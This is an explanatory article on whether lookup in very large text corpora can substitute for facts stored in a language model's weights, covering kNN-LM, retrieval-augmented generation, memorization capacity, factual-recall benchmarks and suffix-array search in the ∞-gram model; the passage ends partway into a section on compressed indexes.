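# Can retrieval over very large text corpora replace the knowledge stored in a language model's weights?

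## What are the two places a language model can keep knowledge?

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), the passage begins "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", and a good model gives a fair probability to "blue" or "clear" and almost none to "refrigerator". Chatbots generate text by repeating this step. The program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the passage and predicts again.

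Predicting text well takes factual knowledge as well as grammar. Continuing the phrase "Georges Bizet composed", for example, takes some knowledge of opera. Modern language models store facts like this in their weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. The facts can instead stay in a collection of text that the model searches while it predicts. Researchers have built searchable collections of up to 5 trillion tokens, and some of them have asked whether lookup could do part of what the weights now do.

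### One fact, stored twice

Knowledge stored in a model's weights is called parametric memory. Developers fix the number of weights before training starts. Training then repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token in a large body of text more probable. If Bizet and *Carmen* appear together often enough, the weights come to favour "Carmen" after "Bizet's", but nobody can point to a single weight that holds the fact. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes facts in weights as entangled with the network's general handling of language, so correcting or deleting one usually requires further training, which often somewhat weakens the model's other abilities.

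Nonparametric memory keeps the same fact in text, or in stored examples made from text. The text that the model searches is its reference corpus, which may or may not be the text it trained on. An index, a data structure that works like the index at the back of a book, makes the corpus quick to search. A fact can be added by adding a document, without changing the weights. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory methods, lists the attractions of this kind of storage as being able to inspect, delete and correct knowledge directly.

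*Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) compares the two memories, a network's weights and a searchable store of text, on one example. A network of 247 million weights, trained on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia, was given a passage about a singer whose first operatic role was Micaela in Bizet's "Carmen". The passage stopped just before the title, and the network gave "Carmen" a probability of 0.167. The paper's lookup method, kNN-LM, then searched the same 103 million tokens for contexts whose internal representations resembled the current one, and collected the tokens that followed them. Lookup gave "Carmen" a probability of 0.624. More than half of that came from a single sentence about Mahler bringing Bizet's opera to a theatre. Another stored sentence, about a piano piece on themes from Bizet, raised the probability of the wrong token, "opera".

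The network had also trained on the Mahler sentence, so both memories had the same source, but the weights gave the right answer a probability of only one in six. Khandelwal and colleagues picked the example from cases where lookup did much better than the network, so it shows how lookup works but not how much it helps on average.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) did much to popularize the terms "parametric memory" and "nonparametric memory". In its system, the parametric memory was a text-generating network with 400 million weights, and the nonparametric memory was an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. The system found passages relevant to a question and gave them to the network along with the question. When it wrote a quiz clue that mentioned two Hemingway novels, the choice of passage mattered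 a great deal at the start of each title and hardly at all after the title's first token. Given only "The Sun", the same kind of network without any passages completed the title as "The Sun Also Rises". The passages had therefore supplied the choice of book, while the weights held enough knowledge to complete its title.

The share of knowledge kept in the weights rather than in the text corpus can therefore vary. But at least in the systems relevant here, some weights are always needed to turn retrieved text into a prediction, and in kNN-LM the weights also determine which stored contexts count as similar.

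### Perplexity

Researchers score a language model by its perplexity on text that it has not seen. They note the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, multiply these probabilities together, invert the product, and take the Nth root, where N is the number of tokens:

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, its inverse is 64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. This means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and the minimum is 1, which requires the model to give every token a probability of 1. Perplexity has no upper limit and becomes infinite if the model gives any token a probability of zero.

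Jurafsky and Martin report the perplexity of three simple models that estimate probabilities from word counts in 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. On new articles from the paper, the model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962, the model that used the previous word had 170, and the model that used the previous two words had 109.

Perplexity can also be expressed in bits per token. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, a token with probability 1/4 takes two, and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. The example therefore takes six bits, or two per token, and 2² gives the perplexity of 4. Perplexities are comparable only between models that split text into the same tokens, so researchers often report bits per byte instead, which is the total number of bits divided by the text's size in bytes. If the three tokens fill 12 bytes, the result is half a bit per byte.

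Next-token prediction is an important measure in the field because a model that predicts text well can compress it into few bits, and compressing a very large corpus rewards any regularity the model can learn, including facts. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity as a common yardstick for comparing developers' models and publishes OpenAI's own record as a first step. Cotra and Denain (2026) use that record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that the logarithm of perplexity on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. Lookup methods now compete with weights that are improving, by this measure, about seven times faster than when most of the research on lookup appeared.

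### Mixing the two predictions

The simplest way to use both memories is to let each make its own prediction and take a weighted average:

final probability = λ × lookup + (1 − λ) × neural

Here "lookup" and "neural" are the probabilities that the search and the network give to the same token, and λ, the interpolation weight, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far to trust the search. Khandelwal and colleagues tuned λ on held-out Wikipedia text and found that 0.25 worked best. For "Carmen" this gives

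0.25 × 0.624 + 0.75 × 0.167 = 0.156 + 0.125 = 0.281

The right token goes from a probability of 0.167 to 0.281, and its cost falls from 2.58 bits to 1.83.

If the search had found nothing useful and given "Carmen" a probability of zero, the final probability would have been 0.125 and the loss would have risen to 3 bits. With λ at 0.25, a complete miss adds 0.42 bits to the loss on any token, which is the most that lookup can add. A hit helps more when the network's own prediction is worse. If the network gave the right token 0.001 and lookup gives it 1, the mixture reduces the loss by about 8 bits. If the network already gave it 0.95, the same perfect lookup reduces the loss by only about 0.02 bits. Nearly all the gain therefore has to come from tokens the network predicts poorly, and the small increases in loss on other tokens reduce that gain.

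Using a single λ for every token is therefore crude. *Generalizing and Hybridizing Count-based and Neural Language Models* (Neubig and Dyer, 2016) traces the mixing formula to work by Jelinek and Mercer in 1980. People have long varied the mixing weight with the context, giving the counts more weight where there are more of them. Neubig and Dyer had a neural network set the mixing weights for each prediction.

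The system of Lewis and colleagues gives the retrieved text to the network as extra input, and the network's own computation, rather than a λ of this kind, determines how much the text affects the output. This approach can use a passage that contains a clue to the answer but not the answer itself, which a method that copies the next token cannot do. It also requires more of the network, which has to interpret the passage.

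### Counting, forgetting and looking up again

Lookup is the older of the two ideas. In 1913 Andrey Markov used 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* to estimate how likely a vowel was, given the letters just before it. By the 1970s, groups at IBM and Carnegie Mellon were using counts of word sequences, called n-grams (where n is the number of words), for speech recognition. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from a small collection of questions to a restaurant guide. In it, "want" occurs 927 times and "to" follows it 608 times, so the probability of "to" after "want" is 608 divided by 927, or 0.66.

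Google took this approach close to its limit. *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* (Franz and Brants, 2006) announced the public release, on six DVDs, of counts from a trillion words of web text. The release included every five-word sequence that occurred at least 40 times, about 1.2 billion in all. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) described a larger table for Google's translation research, with up to 300 billion n-grams of at most five words, drawn from up to 2 trillion tokens. *Distributed Language Models* (Brants and Xu, 2009) reported that translation was still improving at a nearly constant rate with each doubling of the text.

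Tables of counts had two faults that more text could not fix. They grow so quickly with sequence length that five words was the practical limit, so the models ignored everything earlier in the passage. They also rely on exact matches, so a count for "Dickens wrote" does not help predict what follows "Dickens is the author of". Neural networks represent words and contexts as vectors, lists of numbers in which similar contexts lie close together, so they can apply what they learn from one phrasing to another. Neubig and Dyer noted during the transition that neural models often predicted better than counting models, even though the largest neural models had trained on a fraction of the text. Counting models nearly disappeared from language modelling soon afterwards.

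Lookup came back in 2019 with kNN-LM, which combined it with a neural network. Lewis and colleagues also combined the two in 2020. In 2022 Borgeaud and colleagues published RETRO, a transformer (the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models) that reads passages from a large corpus while it predicts. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) revived counting. Its ∞-gram model has no five-word limit and counts what followed the longest stretch of the current context that occurs anywhere in the corpus. Most recently, Feldman and colleagues try to keep facts out of the weights during training.

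### What would count as replacing the weights

Khandelwal and colleagues asked, "can retrieving nearest neighbors from data be a substitute for training on it?" They compared a network trained on 3 billion tokens with a network of the same design that had trained on 100 million and could search the other 3 billion. Success would show that retrieval can reduce training, but not the number of weights, since the two networks are the same size. The experiment also measured only perplexity. "Substitute" can mean more than this, and evidence for one meaning is often poor evidence for another.

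The perplexity test measures whether a smaller network with a corpus can predict text as well as a larger network without one. It is the easiest of the three tests to run, and most research on lookup reports it.

The task test measures whether the smaller network with its corpus can also do what the larger one does, which includes answering questions, writing and following an argument. Jurafsky and Martin warn that better perplexity usually goes with better results on real tasks but does not guarantee them. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (30 November 2026) that, among reasoning models with downloadable weights, scores on an index of many benchmarks rise over time even when perplexity stays the same, about half as fast as the scores of the best such models overall. Developers get those gains from later stages of training and from letting models work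 longer on a problem. Two systems with the same perplexity can therefore differ a good deal in what they can do. This is a particular concern with lookup, which can lower perplexity by copying phrases that have little to do with any task.

The cost test asks whether the smaller system matches the larger one on both counts at no greater total cost. Fewer weights mean less computing for each token, but the corpus needs storage, every search takes time, and the network has to process the retrieved text. To avoid this overhead, *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) trains what retrieved text contributes into a small added set of weights, so that the model can answer without searching. Training a larger network is a one-time expense, while searching adds an expense to every answer, so a system that is cheaper for a thousand questions may be more expensive for a billion.

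## How much can weights hold, and which facts do they lose?

Running a search for every answer is worthwhile only if the weights cannot hold the same knowledge or training does not reliably store it there. Researchers have measured how much information the weights can hold and tested which facts trained models fail to recall. For current large models, the evidence suggests that getting rarely mentioned facts into the weights is a bigger problem than a shortage of space.

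### Bits per parameter

The storage a fact needs depends on how many alternatives could have been true. If a person might work for any of 263 employers, recording the right one takes log₂ 263, or about 8 bits. The bits for separate facts add up, as long as no fact gives a clue to another. Hazy Research's *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs* (2025) uses this to show that a type of network that can store any pairing of names with values needs a number of parameters (weights) at least proportional to the number of names times the logarithm of the number of possible values. This minimum assumes that each parameter holds a constant number of bits, and the paper's argument doesn't establish what that number is in a trained network.

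Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge a model's weights can hold, using biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They randomly assigned each person a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Because they had chosen the lists of possible values, they knew exactly how much information each biography contained. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and two pronouns, which comes to 47.6 bits per person, plus a few bits for the name. Each biography also gave the city where the person worked, but this added no information because it was always the city of the employer's headquarters.

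They trained networks from scratch on these biographies alone and then measured the probabilities the networks gave to the tokens carrying the facts. If it still took 7.6 bits to pin down a person's details, the network had stored the other 40. Adding this up over all the people and dividing by the number of parameters gave the capacity. Networks of the GPT-2 design, with between 1 million and 500 million parameters, peaked at about 2 bits per parameter whatever their depth or width, and none exceeded 2.3. At that rate, ten million of these people need roughly 260 million parameters. Rounding each parameter from 16 bits to 8 after training barely reduced the capacity, while rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. The facts were also stored in a usable form, since with some further training the networks could answer questions such as "What is Anya Forger's birthday?"

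Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-2-style networks on random strings instead of text. Each string had 64 tokens, each chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token takes 11 bits and a string takes 704. The strings have no pattern to learn, so a network can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. The amount memorized is the total information in the strings minus the bits still needed to encode them with the trained network's help.

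As Morris and colleagues added strings, the total amount memorized rose and then leveled off. For a network with 6.9 million parameters, the limit was about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 complete strings. Across sixteen network shapes, the average was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision added little storage. The paper's headline figure is about 3.6. These are lower bounds on capacity, since training may not find the best way to pack information into a network.

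The two constants differ by almost a factor of two, and other estimates differ by more. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the design of Morris and colleagues but trained networks to memorize random labels, and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. The figure evidently depends on what a network has to store and how it trains, so 2 to 3.6 bits is reasonable only as a working range.

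### Seventy billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters holds 140 billion bits, or about 18 gigabytes. At 3.6 bits, it holds about 32 gigabytes. A corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, with two bytes for each token, takes up 2.8 terabytes even before anyone builds an index for it. The weights could therefore hold about 1% of the corpus by size. (This assumes that rates measured on networks of at most 500 million parameters also apply to a network more than a hundred times larger.)

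Much of a corpus is wording or repeated facts, so the model doesn't necessarily lose 99% of the knowledge in it. The sample biography in Allen-Zhu and Li's paper is about 330 characters long, which is more than 2,600 bits as plain text, but it contains only about 48 bits of facts. Nearly all the rest is spelling, grammar and stock phrases such as "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members", which a network can learn once and reuse for every person. Large corpora also repeat facts. If a million web pages give the capital of the United States, the weights need to hold it only once.

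Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia, at 4.5 billion words, and all English textbooks, at fewer than 16 billion, together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. That is at most 0.7 bits per word and would fit into 7 billion parameters. If a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words, were equally dense, it would contain about 700 billion bits, which is three to five times what 70 billion parameters hold. This overstates the gap because it counts every repetition as a new fact. However, the estimate for Wikipedia and textbooks is an informed guess, and the weights also have to hold grammar, other languages, programming and everything else the model can do. Capacity alone therefore does not show how much a 70-billion-parameter model has to leave out.

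Networks also change what they store when they run short of space. Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment on real web text with all duplicates removed, and separated information about the particular passages in the training set from information about the general patterns that produce such text. For example, a network that answers "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" may have memorized the answer or may be able to multiply.

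When the training set was small, the networks memorized its passages. Once the text contained more information than the networks could hold, they memorized individual passages less and began to predict new text better. Morris and colleagues suggest that a network without room for every passage has to share information between passages, and that this sharing produces general patterns. They also tested whether networks could complete a training passage from its first 32 tokens. Networks trained on very small sets completed every passage, while those trained on very large sets completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen, so the remaining completions were of text that could be predicted from general patterns.

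Generalization of this kind improves a model's skills but does little for its recall of arbitrary facts. No general pattern gives the birth date of a minor painter, so a network must memorize the date or lose it, much like one of the random strings. Models tend to retain such facts when the training text repeats them, but Morris and colleagues had deliberately removed repetition from their text.

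### Rare facts

The figure of 2 bits per parameter holds only for facts that appear about 1,000 times in training. When each fact appeared 100 times, Allen-Zhu and Li found that capacity fell to about 1 bit. Every biography in these experiments was worth memorizing, unlike much web text. They therefore mixed in junk, so that only one token in eight came from a useful biography. With each useful fact still appearing 100 times, the junk cut the network's capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. If this result carried over to larger models, a model with 70 billion parameters would hold less than half a gigabyte of such facts.

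Repeating the useful facts more often removed most of the loss. Compared with the same junk-free baseline of 100 mentions, the loss was threefold when the useful facts appeared 300 times and only 1.3-fold when they appeared 1,000 times. Putting a special token in front of every useful biography, as if each Wikipedia paragraph began with the name of the site, reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold. During training the networks learned to favour text with the token, although the training did not label it as more valuable. Adding such a token is an easy remedy for facts that appear on reliable sites, but it does not help with a fact that appears only a few times anywhere.

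Two 2023 studies, by Kandpal and colleagues and by Mallen and colleagues, found that recall outside the laboratory also depended on how often a fact appeared and on the size of the model. Newer models recall far more than the ones in those studies, so the question now is how rare a fact can be before they fail to recall it.

### Answering without search

The usual test of what a model's weights hold is a set of short factual questions that the model has to answer without looking anything up. OpenAI released one such set, SimpleQA, in late 2024, with 4,326 questions, after older sets had become too easy. It had faults, including wrong answers in the key and 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian towns. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut it to 1,000 questions with corrected answers and a better spread of topics. One question asks for the birth date of the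 Algerian artist Mohammed Racim, and another for the number of games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra basketball team in the 2017–18 season.

In September 2025, the best model Haas and colleagues tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 55.3% of the questions correctly without tools. OpenAI's o3 answered 51.6% and GPT-5 50.9%. Smaller models in the same families did much worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 27.8% and Flash Lite 10.2%, which fits the earlier finding that recall depends on size. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, against 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stronger models have come out since and probably score higher. With search switched on, scores in the September tests were already nearly perfect.

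The question set is harder than a fair sample of obscure facts, so these percentages do not measure the share of all facts that a model knows. When Haas and colleagues had to choose between similar questions, they kept ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly.

Scores also depend on how readily a model guesses. Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions and got 54.1% of those right, so its overall score was 19.2%. GPT-5 attempted nearly all of them and was right about equally often on the ones it attempted. The overall scores therefore exaggerate the difference in what the two models had stored, although Claude Opus 4 may have skipped the questions on which it would have done worst. The research group Epoch AI runs the test itself, and since August 2026 it has told models to give their single best guess. According to its *SimpleQA Verified*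 page, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of the questions without that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. The instruction reduced the average rate of declining from 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI withdrew its older scores, and comparisons between companies from before August 2026 deserve some caution.

A model might fail such a question because its training text never contained the answer, rather than because its weights lost it. Haas and colleagues reduced this problem by dropping questions whose source pages belonged to publishers that restrict AI companies' use of their sites. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) goes further by testing recall only with questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, which developers very probably train on. Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors on this test than Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Google DeepMind, so a better model can recover many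 of the facts that its predecessor missed. The models still could not produce a sizable share of the facts, although they had very likely seen them in training.

### A limit that more training cannot remove

In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) prove that the number of facts a model can memorize is limited by its number of parameters, but that a model of fixed size can recall any number of facts if it has a suitable lookup tool. Odonnat (2026) set out the assumptions in a talk on the paper.

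In this setting, a fact consists of a name, an attribute and a value, such as Kim Perial, birthplace, United Kingdom. The networks share one design and differ only in their weights. By the theorem, if the design can perfectly recall every possible set of facts, given suitable weights for each set, the number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to the number of facts.

A counting argument like the one from Hazy Research shows why a bound of this form holds. Suppose there are F facts, each with V possible values. The number of possible sets of facts is V multiplied by itself F times. One network cannot give two different answers to the same question, so each set of facts needs its own setting of the weights. If each of P parameters holds b bits, there are 2^(b × P) settings, and therefore

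P ≥ F × log₂ V / b

At 2 bits per parameter, storing a billion facts of 8 bits each requires 4 billion parameters. By the same formula, 70 billion parameters have room for more than 17 billion such facts, so this limit is loose for today's large models.

The lookup result is proved by constructing a model. To answer a question about Kim Perial's birthplace, the model writes a database query containing the attribute and the name, then copies the returned value into its answer. Both steps work the same way for any name, so the number of parameters does not depend on how many people the database contains.

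Odonnat reports experiments in which small networks, trained from scratch on invented facts, behaved much as the theorems predict. When the networks had to memorize the facts, the size needed to recall 95% of them grew linearly with the number of facts. When they could query a database, the required size stopped growing after a certain point. Networks with a database still memorized the facts when trained on only a few. With larger training sets, they learned a general rule for writing queries, which also worked on databases they had not seen.

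The team also added as many as 50,000 new facts to existing models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. Memorizing the facts took many more training steps than learning to query and lowered the models' scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, while the models that learned to query kept their scores. This may be the more practical result, because it concerns facts added after a model is finished.

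The theorem on memorization assumes arbitrary facts, but real facts are often related. In Odonnat's experiments, smaller networks were enough when the facts were correlated. Similarly, the city of work in the invented biographies took no extra capacity to store once the employer was known. The theorem also requires perfect recall of every fact, while a real model can do without facts that nobody asks about. The theorem on lookup shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it, and it does not count the resources needed for the database and each query.

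The theorem's largest omission is search. Its model receives a question that names the person and the attribute, and its database has exactly one matching entry. Someone writing an essay may need a fact without having in mind a question that would lead to it. Ordinary text also has no labelled entries, so a system that relies on it must first find the right sentence among trillions of tokens.

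## How does exact lookup in a trillion-token corpus work?

An n-gram model estimates the probability of the next token by dividing one count by another. In the restaurant questions, the probability of "to" after "want" is the count of "want to" divided by the count of "want". In principle, the same calculation works for a context of any length, such as "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully".

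Exact lookup rarely works with whole sentences. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, point out that even the entire web is too small, because people keep writing new sentences. An n-gram model therefore keeps only the last n − 1 words of the context. A 2-gram model of the Walden Pond passage uses only the word "beautifully", so it finds plenty of examples, but few of them are about water.

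Longer contexts predict the next word better, but they soon become too rare to have examples in the corpus. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words and use 29,066 different ones, which allows about 7 × 10¹⁷ four-word sequences, and almost none of them can occur in the works. After "It cannot be", a model that counts four-word sequences in Shakespeare gives all but seven words a probability of zero.

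Storing the counts in a table makes this dilemma worse. Liu and colleagues put the size of a 5-gram table for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens at 28 terabytes. Google's 2006 release was far smaller because Franz and Brants left out uncommon sequences, which probably removed most of the facts that are rarely mentioned. A table for sequences of every length is infeasible, since Liu and colleagues calculate that their 5 trillion tokens contain at least 2 quadrillion different sequences, not counting those that cross document boundaries.

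### Backing off to the longest match

The traditional remedy is backoff, which uses a long context if the corpus contains it and a shorter one otherwise. Ordinary backoff makes this choice separately for each candidate token. It counts how often the candidate follows the long context, and if the count is zero, it drops the context's earliest token and tries again.

A corpus of eleven tokens, counting the full stops, shows what goes wrong:

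the cat sat on the mat . the cat ate .

Suppose a passage ends "and the cat". The phrase "the cat" occurs twice in the corpus, once before "sat" and once before "ate", so ordinary backoff gives each of those a probability of 1/2, which already adds up to 1. But "mat" never follows "the cat", or even "cat", so backoff drops the whole context and gives "mat" its overall frequency in the corpus, 1/11. Doing the same for "the", "cat", "on" and the full stop brings the total to 20/11, or about 1.8. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so methods such as Katz backoff lower the probabilities of the tokens that did follow the long context to make room for the rest.

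The ∞-gram model of Liu and colleagues avoids the problem by backing off only when the context itself does not occur in the corpus. If s is the longest ending of the context that occurs anywhere in the corpus, then

P(next token | context) = count(s followed by that token) / count(s)

The effective n is one plus the number of tokens in s. For "and the cat", the search finds "cat" and "the cat" but not "and the cat", since "and" is not in the corpus. So s is "the cat", the effective n is 3 and the denominator is 2. The model gives a probability of 1/2 each to "sat" and "ate", and zero to everything else.

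These probabilities add up to 1. Since s depends only on the context, every candidate token has the same denominator. The numerators add up to that denominator because each occurrence of s has exactly one next token, except an occurrence at the very end of the corpus, which makes no practical difference when the corpus is large. If even the last token of the context is missing from the corpus, s is empty and the model falls back on the overall frequency of each token.

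Now suppose the passage ends "she fell asleep on the". The corpus contains "on the" but not "asleep on the". "On the" occurs once, before "mat", so the effective n is again 3 and "mat" gets a probability of 1. Liu and colleagues call an estimate sparse when, as here, only one token follows the matched text in the corpus. Matching only "the" would have given "cat" 2/3 and "mat" 1/3, so one more token of context changed the most likely next token from "cat" to "mat".

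This sparse estimate is based on a single occurrence, but others are based on many. In a trillion-token corpus, Liu and colleagues found the words "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern" 42 times, always followed by "Approach", the last word of a textbook's title.

The *Python Package* documentation for Infini-gram, the search engine that Liu and colleagues built, shows a real lookup in 394 million tokens from the Pile, a public collection of varied text. The context is "I love natural language". Because "love natural language" never occurs in this corpus, the lookup ignores "I love" and uses only "natural language". That phrase occurs 257 times, and "processing" follows it 76 times, so the ∞-gram probability of "processing" is 76/257, or 0.296.

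Matches are usually longer than this in a larger corpus. Using 360 billion tokens of the Pile as the reference corpus, Liu and colleagues found a median effective n of 7 and a mean of 9.1 on new documents. The effective n was at least 5 for more than 90% of tokens, so a 5-gram table would often have discarded context that the corpus could match. More than half of the estimates were sparse, and these were right more often than the others.

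Liu and colleagues observed that the ∞-gram model often finished long words such as "hippopotamus", common phrases, and names that the passage had already begun, such as "Trinity College" after "educated at Tr". It was not very good at producing the first token of a name. That usually requires some knowledge of what the passage is about, which a few tokens of exact context often don't provide.

### Why counting needs a neural partner

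The ∞-gram model gives most of the vocabulary a probability of zero. If the passage continues "and the cat slept", the model gives "slept" a probability of zero, and a single zero like this makes the perplexity of the whole text infinite. Liu and colleagues therefore do not calculate a perplexity for the ∞-gram model alone. They mix its prediction with a neural network's, using the weighted average described earlier. The network gives every token at least a small probability, so it serves the same purpose as discounting in Katz backoff.

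Sparse estimates are more reliable, so Liu and colleagues use two interpolation weights, one for sparse estimates and one for the rest, and tune both on held-out text. The combination lowers perplexity considerably.

Mixing also requires the index and the network to split text into the same tokens, which differ between model families. Liu and colleagues therefore had to build three versions of their index to cover GPT-2 and its relatives, Llama 2, and a family of models called SILO.

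### Sorting every suffix

The ∞-gram formula requires a program that can count the occurrences of a sequence of any length without a table of counts. Infini-gram does this with a suffix array. A suffix is the text from some position to the end of the corpus, so there is one suffix for each token. Any sequence in the corpus is the beginning of some suffix. A suffix array puts the suffixes in alphabetical order, so all occurrences of a sequence sit next to each other, like the words beginning with "inter" in a dictionary.

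Here are the suffixes of the small corpus in order, with full stops ahead of letters:

| Row | Starts at token | Suffix | Token before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | . | ate |
| 2 | 7 | . the cat ate . | mat |
| 3 | 10 | ate . | cat |
| 4 | 9 | cat ate . | the |
| 5 | 2 | cat sat on the mat … | the |
| 6 | 6 | mat . the cat ate . | the |
| 7 | 4 | on the mat . the … | sat |
| 8 | 3 | sat on the mat . … | cat |
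| 9 | 8 | the cat ate . | . |
| 10 | 1 | the cat sat on the … | (start) |
| 11 | 5 | the mat . the cat … | on |

The suffix array is only the list of starting positions: 11, 7, 10, 9, 2, 6, 4, 3, 8, 1, 5. When the program needs to know what a row contains, it follows the position back to the corpus and reads the text there. (The last column plays no part in this search, but the compressed index described below depends on it.)

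To count "the cat", the program looks for the first matching row by repeatedly checking the middle of the rows that remain. Row 6 begins with "mat", which comes before "the cat" alphabetically, so rows 1 to 6 can't match. Row 9 begins with "the cat", so the first match is row 9 or earlier. Row 8 begins with "sat", so the first match must be row 9. A similar search of the later rows finds that row 10 also matches but row 11, which begins with "the mat", does not. The phrase therefore occurs 11 − 9 = 2 times.

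To find how often "sat" comes next, the program counts "the cat sat". It only has to search rows 9 and 10, because every suffix that begins "the cat sat" also begins "the cat". One of the two rows matches, so the probability of "sat" is 1/2.

The calculation is the same in a real corpus. In the 394-million-token Pile example, the matches for "natural language processing" start at row 365,362,993 and stop before row 365,363,069, so there are 76 matches.

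Each check halves the number of rows that remain, and 2⁴¹ is about 2.2 trillion, so 41 checks are enough for 1.4 trillion tokens. Doubling the corpus adds only one more. Counting how often a sequence of 1,000 tokens occurs takes about as long as counting one of five, because, as Liu and colleagues explain, a computer typically fetches memory in blocks of about 4,000 bytes, and fetching a block takes far longer than comparing the text in it.

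The array holds one position for each token, so its size doesn't depend on the length of the sequences people search for. Each position takes five bytes and the token itself takes two, so 1.4 trillion tokens need about 10 terabytes. A table limited to five-token sequences would need 28 terabytes.

The ∞-gram model also has to find the longest ending of the prompt that occurs in the corpus. If an ending of some length is missing from the corpus, every longer ending is missing too. The program can therefore try lengths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until one fails, then repeatedly halve the gap between the last success and the failure. If the longest match is a 500-token quotation, this takes 18 counts instead of the 501 needed to try every length in turn.

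When scoring a whole document, the search at each token can be shortened further by starting from the previous match, because the match can grow by at most one token at each step. If the last ten tokens occur together in the corpus, then so do the first nine of those ten, which were the end of the context one step earlier.

Generating text takes more work than scoring it, since the program needs the probability of every possible next token. To get exact probabilities, it has to read the token after every occurrence of s, and a common phrase may occur millions of times. According to its documentation, *API Endpoint*, Infini-gram's public search service reads only 1,000 occurrences when there are more, and estimates the probabilities from those. Smaller samples can give inaccurate estimates. In the Python package's example, a limit of 10 raises the estimate for "processing" after "natural language"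 from 0.296 to 0.374, and leaves only seven possible next tokens.

An index of this size has to stay on disk, so most of the 41 checks require a separate disk read. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) reduces the disk reads to one. It sets a maximum search length and stores all sequences of that length in the corpus on disk in alphabetical order. It also keeps a small sample of the list, taken at regular intervals, in main memory. The sample works like the guide words at the top of a dictionary's pages. The program uses it to find the only block on disk that can contain the sequence, then reads that block.

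Yoneda and colleagues found that this makes an exact search about 33 times faster than Infini-gram, but the index is about twice as large. The maximum length is also a drawback for an ∞-gram model, which may need to match a long quotation. Yoneda and colleagues designed their system mainly for people who search a corpus with short phrases.

### Adding and subtracting indexes

Sorting the suffixes requires jumping back and forth through the text, so the whole text has to fit in main memory while the program builds the array. A corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens takes up 2.8 terabytes, and the machine that Liu and colleagues used had about one terabyte of memory. So they divided the corpus into pieces called shards and built a suffix array for each. To count how often a sequence occurs, the program searches all the shards at the same time and adds up the counts.

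Suppose the small corpus has two documents, "the cat sat on the mat ." and "the cat ate .", in separate shards. Each shard contains "the cat" once, so one shard alone would give "sat" a probability of 1 as the next word, and the other would give "ate" a probability of 1. The program therefore has to add the counts from both shards before dividing. The combined counts are two occurrences of "the cat" and one of each continuation, as in the undivided corpus. The program also has to combine the shards before it can determine the effective n, because the longest match may occur in only one of them.

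Separate indexes combine in the same way, so a reference corpus can grow without anyone rebuilding the existing indexes. Liu and colleagues reached 5 trillion tokens by combining four public collections (Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4). Adding the counts gives correct results only if the collections do not overlap, but RedPajama already includes C4, with the same 364,868,892 documents. The total therefore counts C4's 200 billion tokens twice. This does not affect which sequences the search can find, but it gives C4 too much influence on the probabilities.

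We can also remove the second document from the small corpus by building an index of that document alone and subtracting its counts. "The cat" then occurs 2 − 1 = 1 time, "ate" no longer follows it, and the estimate for "sat" becomes sparse. The same method can remove a document from the reference corpus with little computation if its owner objects or it contains test questions.

### Searching a compressed text

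A suffix array with its text takes up several times as much space as the text alone. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the FM-index, a structure that geneticists commonly use to search long DNA sequences. The FM-index can search a text in compressed form, without storing an ordinary copy of the text or the full suffix array.

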